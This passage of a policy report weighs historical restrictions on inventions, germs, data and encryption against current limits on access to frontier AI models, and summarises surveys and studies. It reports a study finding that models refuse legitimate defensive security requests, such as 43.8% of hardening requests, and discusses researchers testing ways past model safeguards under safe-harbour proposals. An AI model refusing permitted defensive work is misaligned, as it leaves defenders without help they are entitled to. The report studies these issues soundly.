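where $S$ is the share of secret patents that received at least one citation, and $N$ is the share for similar patents that reviewers had considered but left public.

Among patents whose owners had no wartime research contract from the government, secret patents from 1945 were 6.4 percentage points more likely than their contemporaries to receive a citation, while those from 1940 were 6.5 points less likely. The difference is about 13 points, and the standard error implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 22 points. Overall, 86% of patents in this group received a citation.

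Gross found no detectable effect for government contractors. One likely reason is that contractors could ask permission to share a secret invention with suppliers they vouched for, much as trusted partners can work with a restricted model today. When both groups were combined, the estimate was 3 points and statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the finding depends on separating them. The difference between the groups was statistically significant, which makes a chance result less likely.

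Two checks support the result. The effect appeared in citations from other owners but not in citations from the inventor's own later patents, as expected if secrecy kept others from knowing about the invention. Because patents listed citations only from February 1947 onward, Gross also tracked new technical words from patent titles. Words that first appeared in secret patents spread less if the patent dated from 1940 than if it dated from 1943 or 1944. This second check is weaker because fewer than 100 of the words came from secret patents.

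Secrecy reduced follow-on work mostly for a few years. Patents filed three to four years after a secret invention were less likely to build on it if it had been kept secret longer, but the difference faded among later patents. Other inventors eventually picked up the ideas, which fits the argument from cumulative innovation that a temporary restriction mainly delays follow-on work.

The firms that received the orders took longer to recover. Among small patent owners (those with fewer than 20 patents before 1940), an owner that had three quarters of its wartime applications in a field ordered secret was about 33 percentage points less likely to patent in that field in 1946–50 than an owner that had a quarter ordered secret. Some of the effect lasted until 1960. Gross found no statistically significant effect for large owners. Small owners may have switched to trade secrets instead of giving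 up research, but Gross thinks this is less likely because large firms usually switch more readily.

Secrecy also kept products off the market. Gross searched the catalogues of the chemical company Du Pont for 572 new chemical terms from wartime patents. About one in ten of the terms from ordinary patents appeared in a given catalogue, but almost none of those from secret patents appeared in the 1944 or 1946 catalogues. By 1949 the two groups no longer differed significantly.

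The policy seems to have kept inventions secret. New terms from secret patents became more common in other patents and in books only from 1945, when the orders ended. Other wartime security rules may partly explain the delay. Gross could not establish the policy's effect on American invention as a whole, because the fields with the most secrecy were growing quickly both before and after the war.

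In 1951 Congress made the power to order inventions kept secret permanent, but limited each order to one year, renewable, and gave inventors a right of appeal. Between 2005 and 2015 the Patent Office issued 1,171 secrecy orders among 5.8 million applications, or about one in 5,000. The American order on frontier models provides no appeal and does not limit how long a model may stay with trusted partners.

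### Laboratory rules after the anthrax letters

The rules on dangerous germs left scientists free to publish but controlled who could handle the material. *Application of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis Techniques for Informing Select Agent Designation* recounts that in 1996 Congress ordered a list of hazardous agents and rules for transferring them and training staff. After someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail in autumn 2001, the USA PATRIOT Act restricted access to these agents, and a 2002 law on bioterrorism strengthened oversight.

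Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez, Veloso and Casman (2010) compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after these laws, using *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the laws did not cover, as a control. Casman told The Scientist (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that every $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and three afterwards. Ebola papers per $1 million fell from 14 to six, while the figure for the control stayed the same, according to Discover (*Patriot Act Made Anthrax Research 5-6x More Expensive*).

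Discover attributes much of the increase to record-keeping, since laboratories had to document how they transported, guarded and used the agents. That is plausible, but Congress also sharply increased spending on biodefence around the time the laws took effect, after the attacks, and some of the money went on new buildings and on drugs and vaccines. If funding had risen tenfold and the number of papers by three quarters, the number of papers per $1 million would have fallen from 17 to three even without any paperwork. The control doesn't rule this out, because funding for research on *Klebsiella* didn't rise in a similar way. The figures are good evidence that each paper cost more, but much weaker evidence that the rules were the main reason.

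Other measures improved after 2002, as scientists published more papers on both agents, new authors joined the field, and more organisations worked together. Research did not gather around a few gatekeeper institutions, although Dias and colleagues had expected it to. CMU Portugal's *Carnegie Mellon researchers show that the USA PATRIOT Act and the Bioterrorism* also reports restrictions on international collaboration. Americans worked with foreign colleagues on more Ebola papers, but on fewer anthrax papers that involved no live, virulent bacteria. Authors also left the field faster than they left *Klebsiella* research.

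According to *Pathogen Security*, the biologists Casadevall and Relman worried that rules like these could slow work on countermeasures and so make society more vulnerable. Restricting an AI model carries the same risk when defenders need it. Counting approved users would not reveal such a slowdown, because a field can attract more people while each of them gets less done.

### Mice, cell lines and census records

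In the 1990s the chemical company DuPont controlled patents on two kinds of genetically engineered mouse, including one that reliably develops cancer. It asked academics for rights over what they discovered with the mice and limited how they could share the animals. In 1998 and 1999 the US National Institutes of Health negotiated agreements that let academics use and share the mice on much easier terms.

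Murray, Aghion and colleagues compared papers about these mice with papers about other laboratory mice that the agreements didn't cover. Citations to the papers about the covered mice rose after the agreements. Much of the increase came from researchers and institutions that had not worked with the mice before, and the new work covered a wider range of topics. This is the most direct evidence for the worry that selecting users by their plans screens out people with unexpected ideas. DuPont's terms also resemble a developer's contract with its customers more closely than a wartime secrecy order does.

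*Climbing atop the Shoulders of Giants* (Furman and Stern, 2011) studied biological resource centres, which store, check and distribute living material such as cell lines. Scientists tend to deposit their most promising material, so its later success could have nothing to do with the centre. The study therefore used collections that moved to a centre for outside reasons, such as a change in the funding or location of the laboratory that held them. Citations to the papers describing this material rose substantially relative to similar papers. A centre makes material easier to get, but it also confirms that the material is what its label says, so access may not explain the whole gain. For AI, the equivalent would be a body that kept a fixed version of each model so that other teams could repeat an experiment.

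The closest parallel to controlled access is the US Census Bureau's system for sharing confidential records about individual people and businesses. Approved researchers analyse the records in secure rooms, and officials check the results before the researchers can take them out. The first room opened in Boston in January 1994. There were seven rooms by 2004, 15 by 2014 and 30 by 2020 (Gray, 2020). Economists in some cities therefore got convenient access years before economists elsewhere.

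*How Does Data Access Shape Science?* (Nagaraj and Tranchero, 2023) used this gradual expansion to estimate how the rooms affected research. After a room opened, economists used the confidential data more and published more policy-relevant work in leading journals. Some of the benefit went to economists who never used the data, because they took up related questions and similar methods. An earlier version of the paper also found that policy documents more often cited economists exposed to a room.

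The expansion made access easier without making the records public, so it is good evidence that a secure arrangement can support more research. It is less certain that a new room would increase research as much elsewhere. Universities lobby and pay for rooms, so the cities that got them early may already have had economists who were about to produce more research.

The benefits were also unequal. *The Importance of Confidential Microdata for Economic Research* (Nagaraj, Stipanicic and Tranchero, 2026) found that users were mostly established researchers at prestigious institutions. The mouse agreements brought in newcomers, probably because a newcomer needed only a mouse and a laboratory. A census project requires an approved proposal, a background check and months of waiting, which a senior professor with a grant can manage more easily than a doctoral student with a deadline.

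### Secrecy, paperwork and exclusion

| Study | What changed | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gross | Secrecy orders on US patents, 1940–45 | Secret and public patents, by filing year | 13 points likelier to receive a citation after short secrecy than after long, for owners without government contracts |
| Dias and colleagues | Security rules for anthrax and Ebola, 2001–02 | Research on an unregulated bacterium | Papers per $1 million down by 82% and 57% |
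| Murray and colleagues | Easier terms for engineered mice, 1998–99 | Papers on other mice | More citations, from more varied research |
| Furman and Stern | Cell lines and other material moved to public centres | Papers on similar material | Substantially more citations |
| Nagaraj and Tranchero | New secure rooms for census data | Economists without a nearby room | More use of the data and more leading publications |

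The estimates can't be ranked by size because they measure different things, but they help separate three ways a restriction can do harm: secrecy, exclusion and paperwork. Gross's citation result mostly reflects secrecy, since other inventors couldn't build on inventions they didn't know about. The retreat of small firms probably has more to do with exclusion, because a firm under an order still knew its own invention but couldn't sell it or get a patent. The laboratory study is the best evidence on paperwork, although the surge in funding makes its results harder to interpret. Researchers already knew the science behind the mice, so the gain came from removing terms that had put them off.

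Different AI restrictions should therefore hinder innovation in different ways. Everyone knew in April that Mythos Preview existed and roughly what it could do, so outsiders were hindered mainly by being unable to use it. Applicants to the security programmes also face paperwork. With the classified American benchmark, the problem is secrecy, which could be reduced by publishing more about the benchmark but not by speeding up approvals or adding partners. Publishing more wouldn't help a hospital still waiting for a model.

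The census rooms show that security and wider access can coexist when the owner pays for both, but opening thirty rooms took 26 years. Structured access through an interface would expand much faster because evaluators wouldn't need to travel, though staff would still have to vet evaluators and check results.

### Export controls on encryption

Governments have controlled cryptography for longer than most civilian research. According to Gross's data, the Patent Office issued secrecy orders on 45% of cryptography applications from 1939 to 1945, and two wartime applications remained secret until 2000. In 1981 an academic study group recommended that American cryptographers voluntarily send papers to the NSA before publication, an early version of today's voluntary reviews.

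In the early 1990s the US government treated strong encryption as a munition. Companies could generally export encryption software only if it used short keys, often of 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values. Each extra bit doubles that number, so the 128-bit keys sold to Americans had $2^{88}$ times as many. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a message protected by Netscape's 40-bit export version in about eight days, using idle time on roughly 120 computers.

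The export rules on encryption also affected research. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued the government because it required a licence before he could publish the source code of an encryption program he had written. The programmer Phil Zimmermann got round the rules by having the source code of his encryption program, PGP, printed as a book, which was legal to export. People abroad then scanned it back into computers.

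The US government moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's controls in 1996. In January 2000 it let companies export most retail encryption products after a technical review. By then foreign firms were selling strong encryption of their own, and online shops needed it to protect credit cards.

The harm from the controls is difficult to quantify because they applied to every American exporter at once, while the internet was growing very fast. They also left a security weakness that lasted much longer than anyone intended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-grade keys, which by then took only hours to break. The software still supported these keys 15 years after the rules had changed, and Americans were vulnerable too.

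The history of encryption controls is a reason for caution about having developers supply weaker models to foreigners, since software tends to stay in use after the rule that shaped it has ended. But the government has a better reason to control a model that finds software flaws, because it can also be used to attack other people, while strong encryption mainly protects its user.

### The request to pause code-breaking research

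Until late 2026, AI developers published much of their work on breaking codes. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme meant to withstand quantum computers. The other worked against a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought the timing could hardly be better because the world was choosing new encryption standards and AI could expose bad ones before people relied on them.

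The later discoveries were more serious. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google told the NSA and CAISI that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on the mathematics behind encryption. They had not broken it, but thought they plausibly could with enough computing power. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, and it is unclear whether all of them did. Intelligence officials feared, among other things, that China might steal the results.

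The New York Times had already reported that the NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research and wanted further work limited to a small team that would coordinate with the agency (summarised by Digg in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports*, 2026). On 8 December the NSA denied that it was slowing AI (Barrett, *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, 2026). The press accounts and the denial are hard to reconcile fully, although an agency could ask for a pause in one line of research and not regard this as slowing AI in general.

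On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the American standards for post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to resist quantum computers. The companies had reported the findings to the government, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. They did not announce a pause, but they promised to finish moving their own systems to the post-quantum standards in the first half of 2027 instead of several years later.

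Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award-winning cryptographer, had argued the day before for careful disclosure but against slowing research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) accepts that defenders may need time before a dangerous finding becomes public. But it argues that people trust a cipher because experts have tried hard to break it and failed, and that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser discloses in the article that she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. The companies that cited her argument in their statement also have an interest in continuing their work.

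Whether to pause the research depends on whether an adversary is more likely to steal a discovery or to make it independently. A pause mainly delays the warning to defenders if Chinese researchers would find the same weakness within months, but it could give defenders more time if those researchers would need years without a stolen copy. Better security around the work could also give defenders more time. Two companies found weaknesses separately, which suggests that such discoveries don't depend on one team's luck, although it isn't public whether they found the same ones. Delay is also harmful because spies can record encrypted messages now and decrypt them once they know how. On the public evidence, Goldwasser has the better argument, since the companies can restrict access to the findings without stopping the search.

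Restricting the findings still hinders outsiders. An independent cryptographer now knows that weaknesses exist, but can't check how serious they are or repair a related system that the companies never examined. Anthropic and OpenAI are also strengthening safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. These safeguards will probably block some of the academics who test ciphers, unless the verification programmes admit them.

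VandeHei also claims that the administration has rejected or pulled back several unreleased models and that its reviews are in some ways "like a secret regulatory regime". The article names no models and gives no reasons. If this is right, the voluntary scheme has been stricter than its text suggests, and developers who were not involved have had no way to learn from the decisions.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

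Speed is the most obvious difference. Secret patents from 1940 waited about 2.3 years longer for approval, relative to public ones, than secret patents from 1945. Spread evenly over that time, the 13-point effect comes to about half a point per month, so a 30-day review would look almost harmless. That probably understates the harm for AI, because Anthropic released the successor to Mythos Preview after nine weeks, which makes a month a large part of a model's useful life. But outsiders can usually work with the previous model, while an inventor in 1942 could learn nothing from a secret patent.

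A laboratory can lock up anthrax and count the vials, but a thief can copy a model's parameters and leave the original in place. Models therefore need tighter security than most of the older technologies did. Restriction can also fail if one group publishes. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) describes how, before the Manhattan Project, Leo Szilard led a campaign to withhold results that could help Germany build an atomic bomb. A French team published its results anyway in 1939, which was enough to show everyone that a chain reaction might be possible.

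The last difference is that a few private companies control access to the best models, and they compete with some of the people who ask for it. DuPont was in a similar position with its mice, and academics got easier terms only after a large public funder negotiated for them. The Census Bureau loses no business when an economist makes good use of its records, so it has little reason to turn away a promising applicant. Secure rooms for frontier models would probably work more like the Census Bureau's if someone other than the developer decided who could use them.

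## What researchers, companies and the public say about access

Surveys and interviews can show what people say they need, fear and trust, which patent counts and merged code can't. Outside researchers say limited access has made them drop projects, and most Americans say they want powerful models tested before release. These answers are less useful for predicting what people will do, and many of the studies included only volunteers.

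### What outside researchers say they need

The most detailed account is *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023), written when GPT-4 was among the leading models. It draws on interviews with 12 AI researchers and a review of 66 safety papers. Seven of the 12, all at universities, said that access often decided whether they pursued a project at all. One said they could not study how models respond to fine-tuning without a practical way to fine-tune one, and the largest downloadable models were too expensive and complicated to train.

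Needs varied by field:

| Field | Access that researchers needed most |
|---|---|
| Evaluation | Large numbers of automated prompts, preferably with fine-tuning |
| Alignment (making models follow their users' wishes) | Fine-tuning, related models of different sizes, details of training |
| Robustness (resisting attacks and unfamiliar inputs) | Fine-tuning, token probabilities, gradients |
| Interpretability | Reading and changing the model's internals |

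Eight interviewees also complained that companies disclosed too little about their models. One researcher published a paper that explained a model's behaviour on the assumption that the company had trained it with human feedback, and learned afterwards that it hadn't.

The papers show the same divide between insiders and outsiders. Company researchers wrote 37 of them and used their employers' own models in 26. University researchers wrote 18 and had that kind of access for one. But a count of papers can't include projects that nobody started, so the interviews are useful despite their small sample.

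Some of this is out of date. The interviewees found the best downloadable models far behind the closed ones, but the gap is now some months, so many of the projects they dropped would be possible today. Among the problems that remain, Brundage and colleagues list companies updating a model partway through a test, or swapping in a weaker version without notice when their servers are busy. If scores suddenly fall, a tester may not be able to tell whether the model is worse at the task or the company has changed it.

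Researchers increasingly want to use the best models as well as study them. The forum post *Model access for third-parties* argues that outside safety researchers should have the same access as a laboratory's own staff, so that they can use large amounts of AI labour to make AI safer. A short evaluation window would not be enough for that work.

The Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, consulted 39 experts, including evaluators and developers, mostly through workshops in late 2025. The resulting report, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), describes a stalemate in which developers restrict access for fear of leaks, and evaluators lack the information to do their work properly. The experts' worries ranged from theft of the model to access that continues after an evaluation has ended. Google supported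 the project. The report doesn't count how many experts held each view, so it is better evidence of which worries exist than of how common they are.

It also uses the three access levels from Charnock and colleagues but places the system prompt in AL2, while they place it in AL1. An evaluator promised "AL1 access" should therefore ask what it includes.

### The fear of bans and lawsuits

Testers often have to break a developer's terms of service, for example by trying to get past a model's safeguards. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) argued that these terms discouraged honest research. A company could close a researcher's account without explanation, and the researcher would lose a tool they also needed for other work. Their paper, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, reported suspensions during public-interest research at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney. Midjourney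 repeatedly suspended the account of an artist who had found that its image generator had a plagiarism problem. It gave no refunds, and repeated suspensions can soon cost a user hundreds of dollars.

Researchers also feared two American laws. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act allows lawsuits over unauthorised access to a computer, and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act allows lawsuits over bypassing technical locks on copyrighted work. Companies had used such laws against security researchers, but it was less clear how they applied to attacks on AI models. NTIA's *AI System Access for Researchers and Other Third Parties*, a US government report, notes that court rulings, including a 2021 Supreme Court decision on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, had not fully removed this fear.

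Longpre and colleagues asked companies to make two promises. Under a **legal safe harbour**, a company would not sue anyone who did good-faith research and followed the company's rules on responsible disclosure. Under a **technical safe harbour**, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts and would offer a transparent appeal if it did. The company would not be the sole judge of good faith. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers and take responsibility for any misuse.

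A company gives up little by making the legal promise, because it protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules. The promise also can't cover criminal law, which a company has no power to waive. The technical promise is harder to keep because a researcher's attempt to extract an attack looks the same as a criminal's until someone investigates. This problem has grown since 2024 as models have become better at hacking. Appeals after the event seem sufficient for research on bias or plagiarism, but approval in advance makes more sense for tests that could produce a working cyberattack.

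Voluntary promises mattered because, according to Mozilla's *External researcher access to closed foundation models* (2024), neither Britain nor the United States required companies to give outside researchers any access.

OpenAI responded to a draft of the proposal by extending its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the scope remained partly unclear. Anthropic and Meta then still reserved the right to decide alone who was acting in good faith. Anthropic and OpenAI have since opened verification programmes, which help the security testers they admit. However, the companies can withdraw their permission, whereas a safe harbour would protect anyone who followed the rules.

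It is hard to tell how common the fear is now. Longpre et al. drew on informal discussions with colleagues, and acknowledged that this left out people too worried to begin such research. But researchers with a grievance may have been more willing to take part. In November, *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) still described lost access and legal threats as risks, but it cites the 2024 proposal for this and adds no new evidence.

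### What security staff report

The SANS Institute, a security training company, surveyed 536 IT and security professionals in 2026. Of these, 78% actively used AI in their security strategy, and 63% reported significant shortcomings in how AI detected or responded to threats, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human* (2026). A year earlier, 50% used AI this way and 45% reported such shortcomings, according to WICPA's *Survey* (2026). People who use a tool more have more chances to see it fail, so the increase in reported shortcomings doesn't prove that the tools got worse.

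Surveys by companies that sell security services need more caution. CybaVerse questioned 141 professionals at a London trade show in June. About nine in ten thought that systems like Mythos would increase cyber risk, reported Greenberg, in *9 in 10 Cyber Leader Think Mythos Will Increase Cyber Risk*. Worried people may have been more willing to stop and answer. If $q$ is the share of worried people among those who answered, and worried visitors were $r$ times as likely to answer as the others, the true share of visitors is

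$$p = \frac{q}{q + r(1-q)}$$

With $q = 0.9$ and $r = 2$, the true share is still 82%, and $r$ would have to be 9 to reduce it to 50%, so self-selection alone probably doesn't explain the result. The bigger weakness is that someone who expects Mythos to increase risk could conclude either that fewer people should have it or that defenders need it urgently.

*Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) measured how often models refused legitimate defensive requests, to test the common complaint that safeguards obstruct defenders. Models refused requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload" 2.72 times as often as neutrally worded ones, and they refused 43.8% of requests for help with making systems harder to attack. They also refused more often when users said they were authorised, perhaps because the models treated the statement as a trick. The results date from March, before the current verification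 programmes, but they show why a defender might want an approved account instead of a better-worded prompt.

Experts told Axios that many companies could protect themselves adequately without a restricted model by improving basic security. According to Axios' *Companies don't need advanced AI to defend against AI-powered hacks* (2026), only about a quarter of last year's recorded attacks on companies with fewer than 1,000 employees exploited a software vulnerability. A model that finds such flaws would help much less against the rest, such as attacks that start with a stolen password.

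### Who the public wants to do the testing

In a September 2025 survey, Gallup found that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. According to Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (2026), 80% in the same survey wanted the government to maintain safety rules even if AI developed more slowly.

Three larger or more recent polls asked about the roles of government and companies. Anthropic (2026) commissioned YouGov to survey almost 52,000 people. The AI Policy Institute, which studies public opinion on AI, published its questions in *AI Toplines* (2026). The polling company Verasight published its results in *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026).

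| Poll and dates | Sample | Question, shortened | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1 November to 11 December 2025 | 51,993 people aged 16 and over | Whom do you trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used? | Independent experts 43%, federal government 20%, AI companies 15% |
| AI Policy Institute, 10–11 June 2026 | 1,007 likely voters | Do you support or oppose government safety testing on AI models? | Support 59%, oppose 23%, not sure 18% |
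| The same | The same | Should government review before release be required or voluntary? | Required 65%, voluntary 22%, not sure 14% |
| Verasight, 18–19 June 2026 | 1,690 adults | Should companies have to get independent, third-party review before deployment? | Support 89%, oppose 12% |
| The same | The same | Whom do you trust more to determine whether the model is safe? | US government 30%, Anthropic 14%, not familiar enough 56% |

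The two polls asked different questions, so the gap between 59% and 89% doesn't mean that support jumped in a week. Verasight asked about independent evaluators and reported only support and opposition. The AI Policy Institute asked about government testing, allowed "not sure", and first presented critics' argument that testing could give the government too much influence and slow American AI. The lower figure better reflects opinion after people have heard an objection. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports 59% to 78% support for oversight across eight wordings. The institute recruited respondents from opt-in web panels and weighted the answers to match the electorate. Weighting corrects for differences in age or education, but not for an unusual interest in answering surveys.

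One of its questions was also out of date, because it described White House officials as "considering" an executive order on formal safety review when Trump had signed the voluntary order eight days earlier. The 65% who supported formal review were therefore not judging the voluntary scheme already in place.

While the government was keeping Fable 5 off the market, Verasight asked people whether they trusted the government or Anthropic. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026) emphasises that twice as many people trusted the government as trusted Anthropic, but more than half of the sample didn't know enough to choose. The question also didn't offer independent experts as an answer, though they were by far the most trusted group in Anthropic's poll.

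Even so, 81% of respondents in Verasight's poll would let the federal government block an AI system that it found to pose a risk. Americans seem to want independent experts to do the testing and the government to be able to act on the results. This is similar to the Federation of American Scientists' proposal to have research centres run the NSA's tests. None of the questions in the table mentioned classified benchmarks or unpublished lists of partners, so the polls are not evidence that Americans support the present arrangement.

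People can also want more regulation while doubting that it will work. The Annenberg Public Policy Center surveyed 1,330 adult citizens in February and March 2026, and 65% said the government had done too little to regulate AI. CBS News reported that two-thirds of Americans doubted government policy would ensure AI is used appropriately.

### Trust among military officers

Surveys of defence staff are rarer and smaller. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) ran a conjoint experiment with officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges. This type of experiment shows people imagined systems whose features vary at random. For example, if officers gave an average trust score of 3.5 out of 5 to systems with a certain kind of human oversight and 3.0 to those without it, that oversight would add half a point. Lushenko found that technical, operational and oversight features all affected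 trust in AI for strategic decisions.

Brookings' *Trust but verify* describes a survey by Lushenko in which nearly 100 officers each rated nine imagined technologies. The more than 800 ratings help to show what changed these officers' minds, but the officers were a convenience sample and not representative of the US military. The survey took place in October 2023, a year before American defence agencies began using Claude, so few of the officers can have used a frontier model at work.

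Later work describes both too little trust in AI and too much. Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a study that found people too reluctant to accept military AI's advice, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. When the system gave explanations, they became less reluctant and weighed the advice more carefully. Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, that Americans often accept a chatbot's wrong answers, and reports that training made cadets more appropriately sceptical. Both could be right, because people are more cautious about an imagined strike than a routine question. In a real campaign with hundreds of targets a day, an officer may accept the AI's advice as readily as people accept a chatbot's answers, despite the high stakes.

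### Companies' positions and interests

OpenAI objected to the limited preview of GPT-5.6 in private as well as in public. Altman told employees that the arrangement was "not our preferred long term model", according to a memo cited by Axios. The company went along with the request because it thought this was the best way to release the model widely within weeks, and it wanted "a repeatable process" for later models.

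OpenAI makes money from wide release, so its position suits its interests, but it has been fairly consistent. In April it was already extending its cyber programme to thousands of verified individuals while Anthropic gave Mythos to a select group (Alger, 2026, *What Are Security Experts Saying About OpenAI’s GPT-5.4-Cyber?*). Its argument that defenders lose out also holds regardless of motive.

Anthropic supports mandatory independent testing and a government power to block or recall dangerous models. The position is more credible because the rules would also bind Anthropic, but a company that already works with several evaluators would find them easier to meet than a new rival would. A legal process would also limit the kind of discretion through which Anthropic lost Fable 5 for 19 days. In Verasight's poll, 43% thought AI companies proposed regulation mainly to benefit themselves, and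 9% thought they did so mainly to protect the public.

After Axios reported that the administration had cleared GPT-5.6 for release, a White House official replied, "No such permission is required or granted," and said release decisions belonged entirely to the companies. That statement may be legally accurate, but the official had reason to deny that a licensing system existed, since the president's order had disclaimed one.

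### Trusting a model and using it

Much of the case for testing depends on cautious buyers adopting a model once a competent body has examined it. None of these surveys tracked whether buyers purchased a model after reading a test report, and their results suggest that trust and use are only loosely related. Lushenko (2023), in *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies*, warned that officers may approve technologies they don't trust. In Verasight's poll, 45% of adults trusted AI tools to give accurate information but only 24% never used them, so at least three in ten must use tools they don't trust to be accurate.

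In Anthropic's survey, people rated AI highly at research and data analysis, yet nearly half did not want AI involved in those tasks in their own jobs. A good test result might convince them that a model works without making them want to use it for that work.

A defence department could measure the effect of testing directly. It could give some purchasing teams, chosen at random, an independent evaluation of the models they were considering and give the others only the developer's documentation. It could then compare which models the teams bought and whether their staff were still using them six months later.
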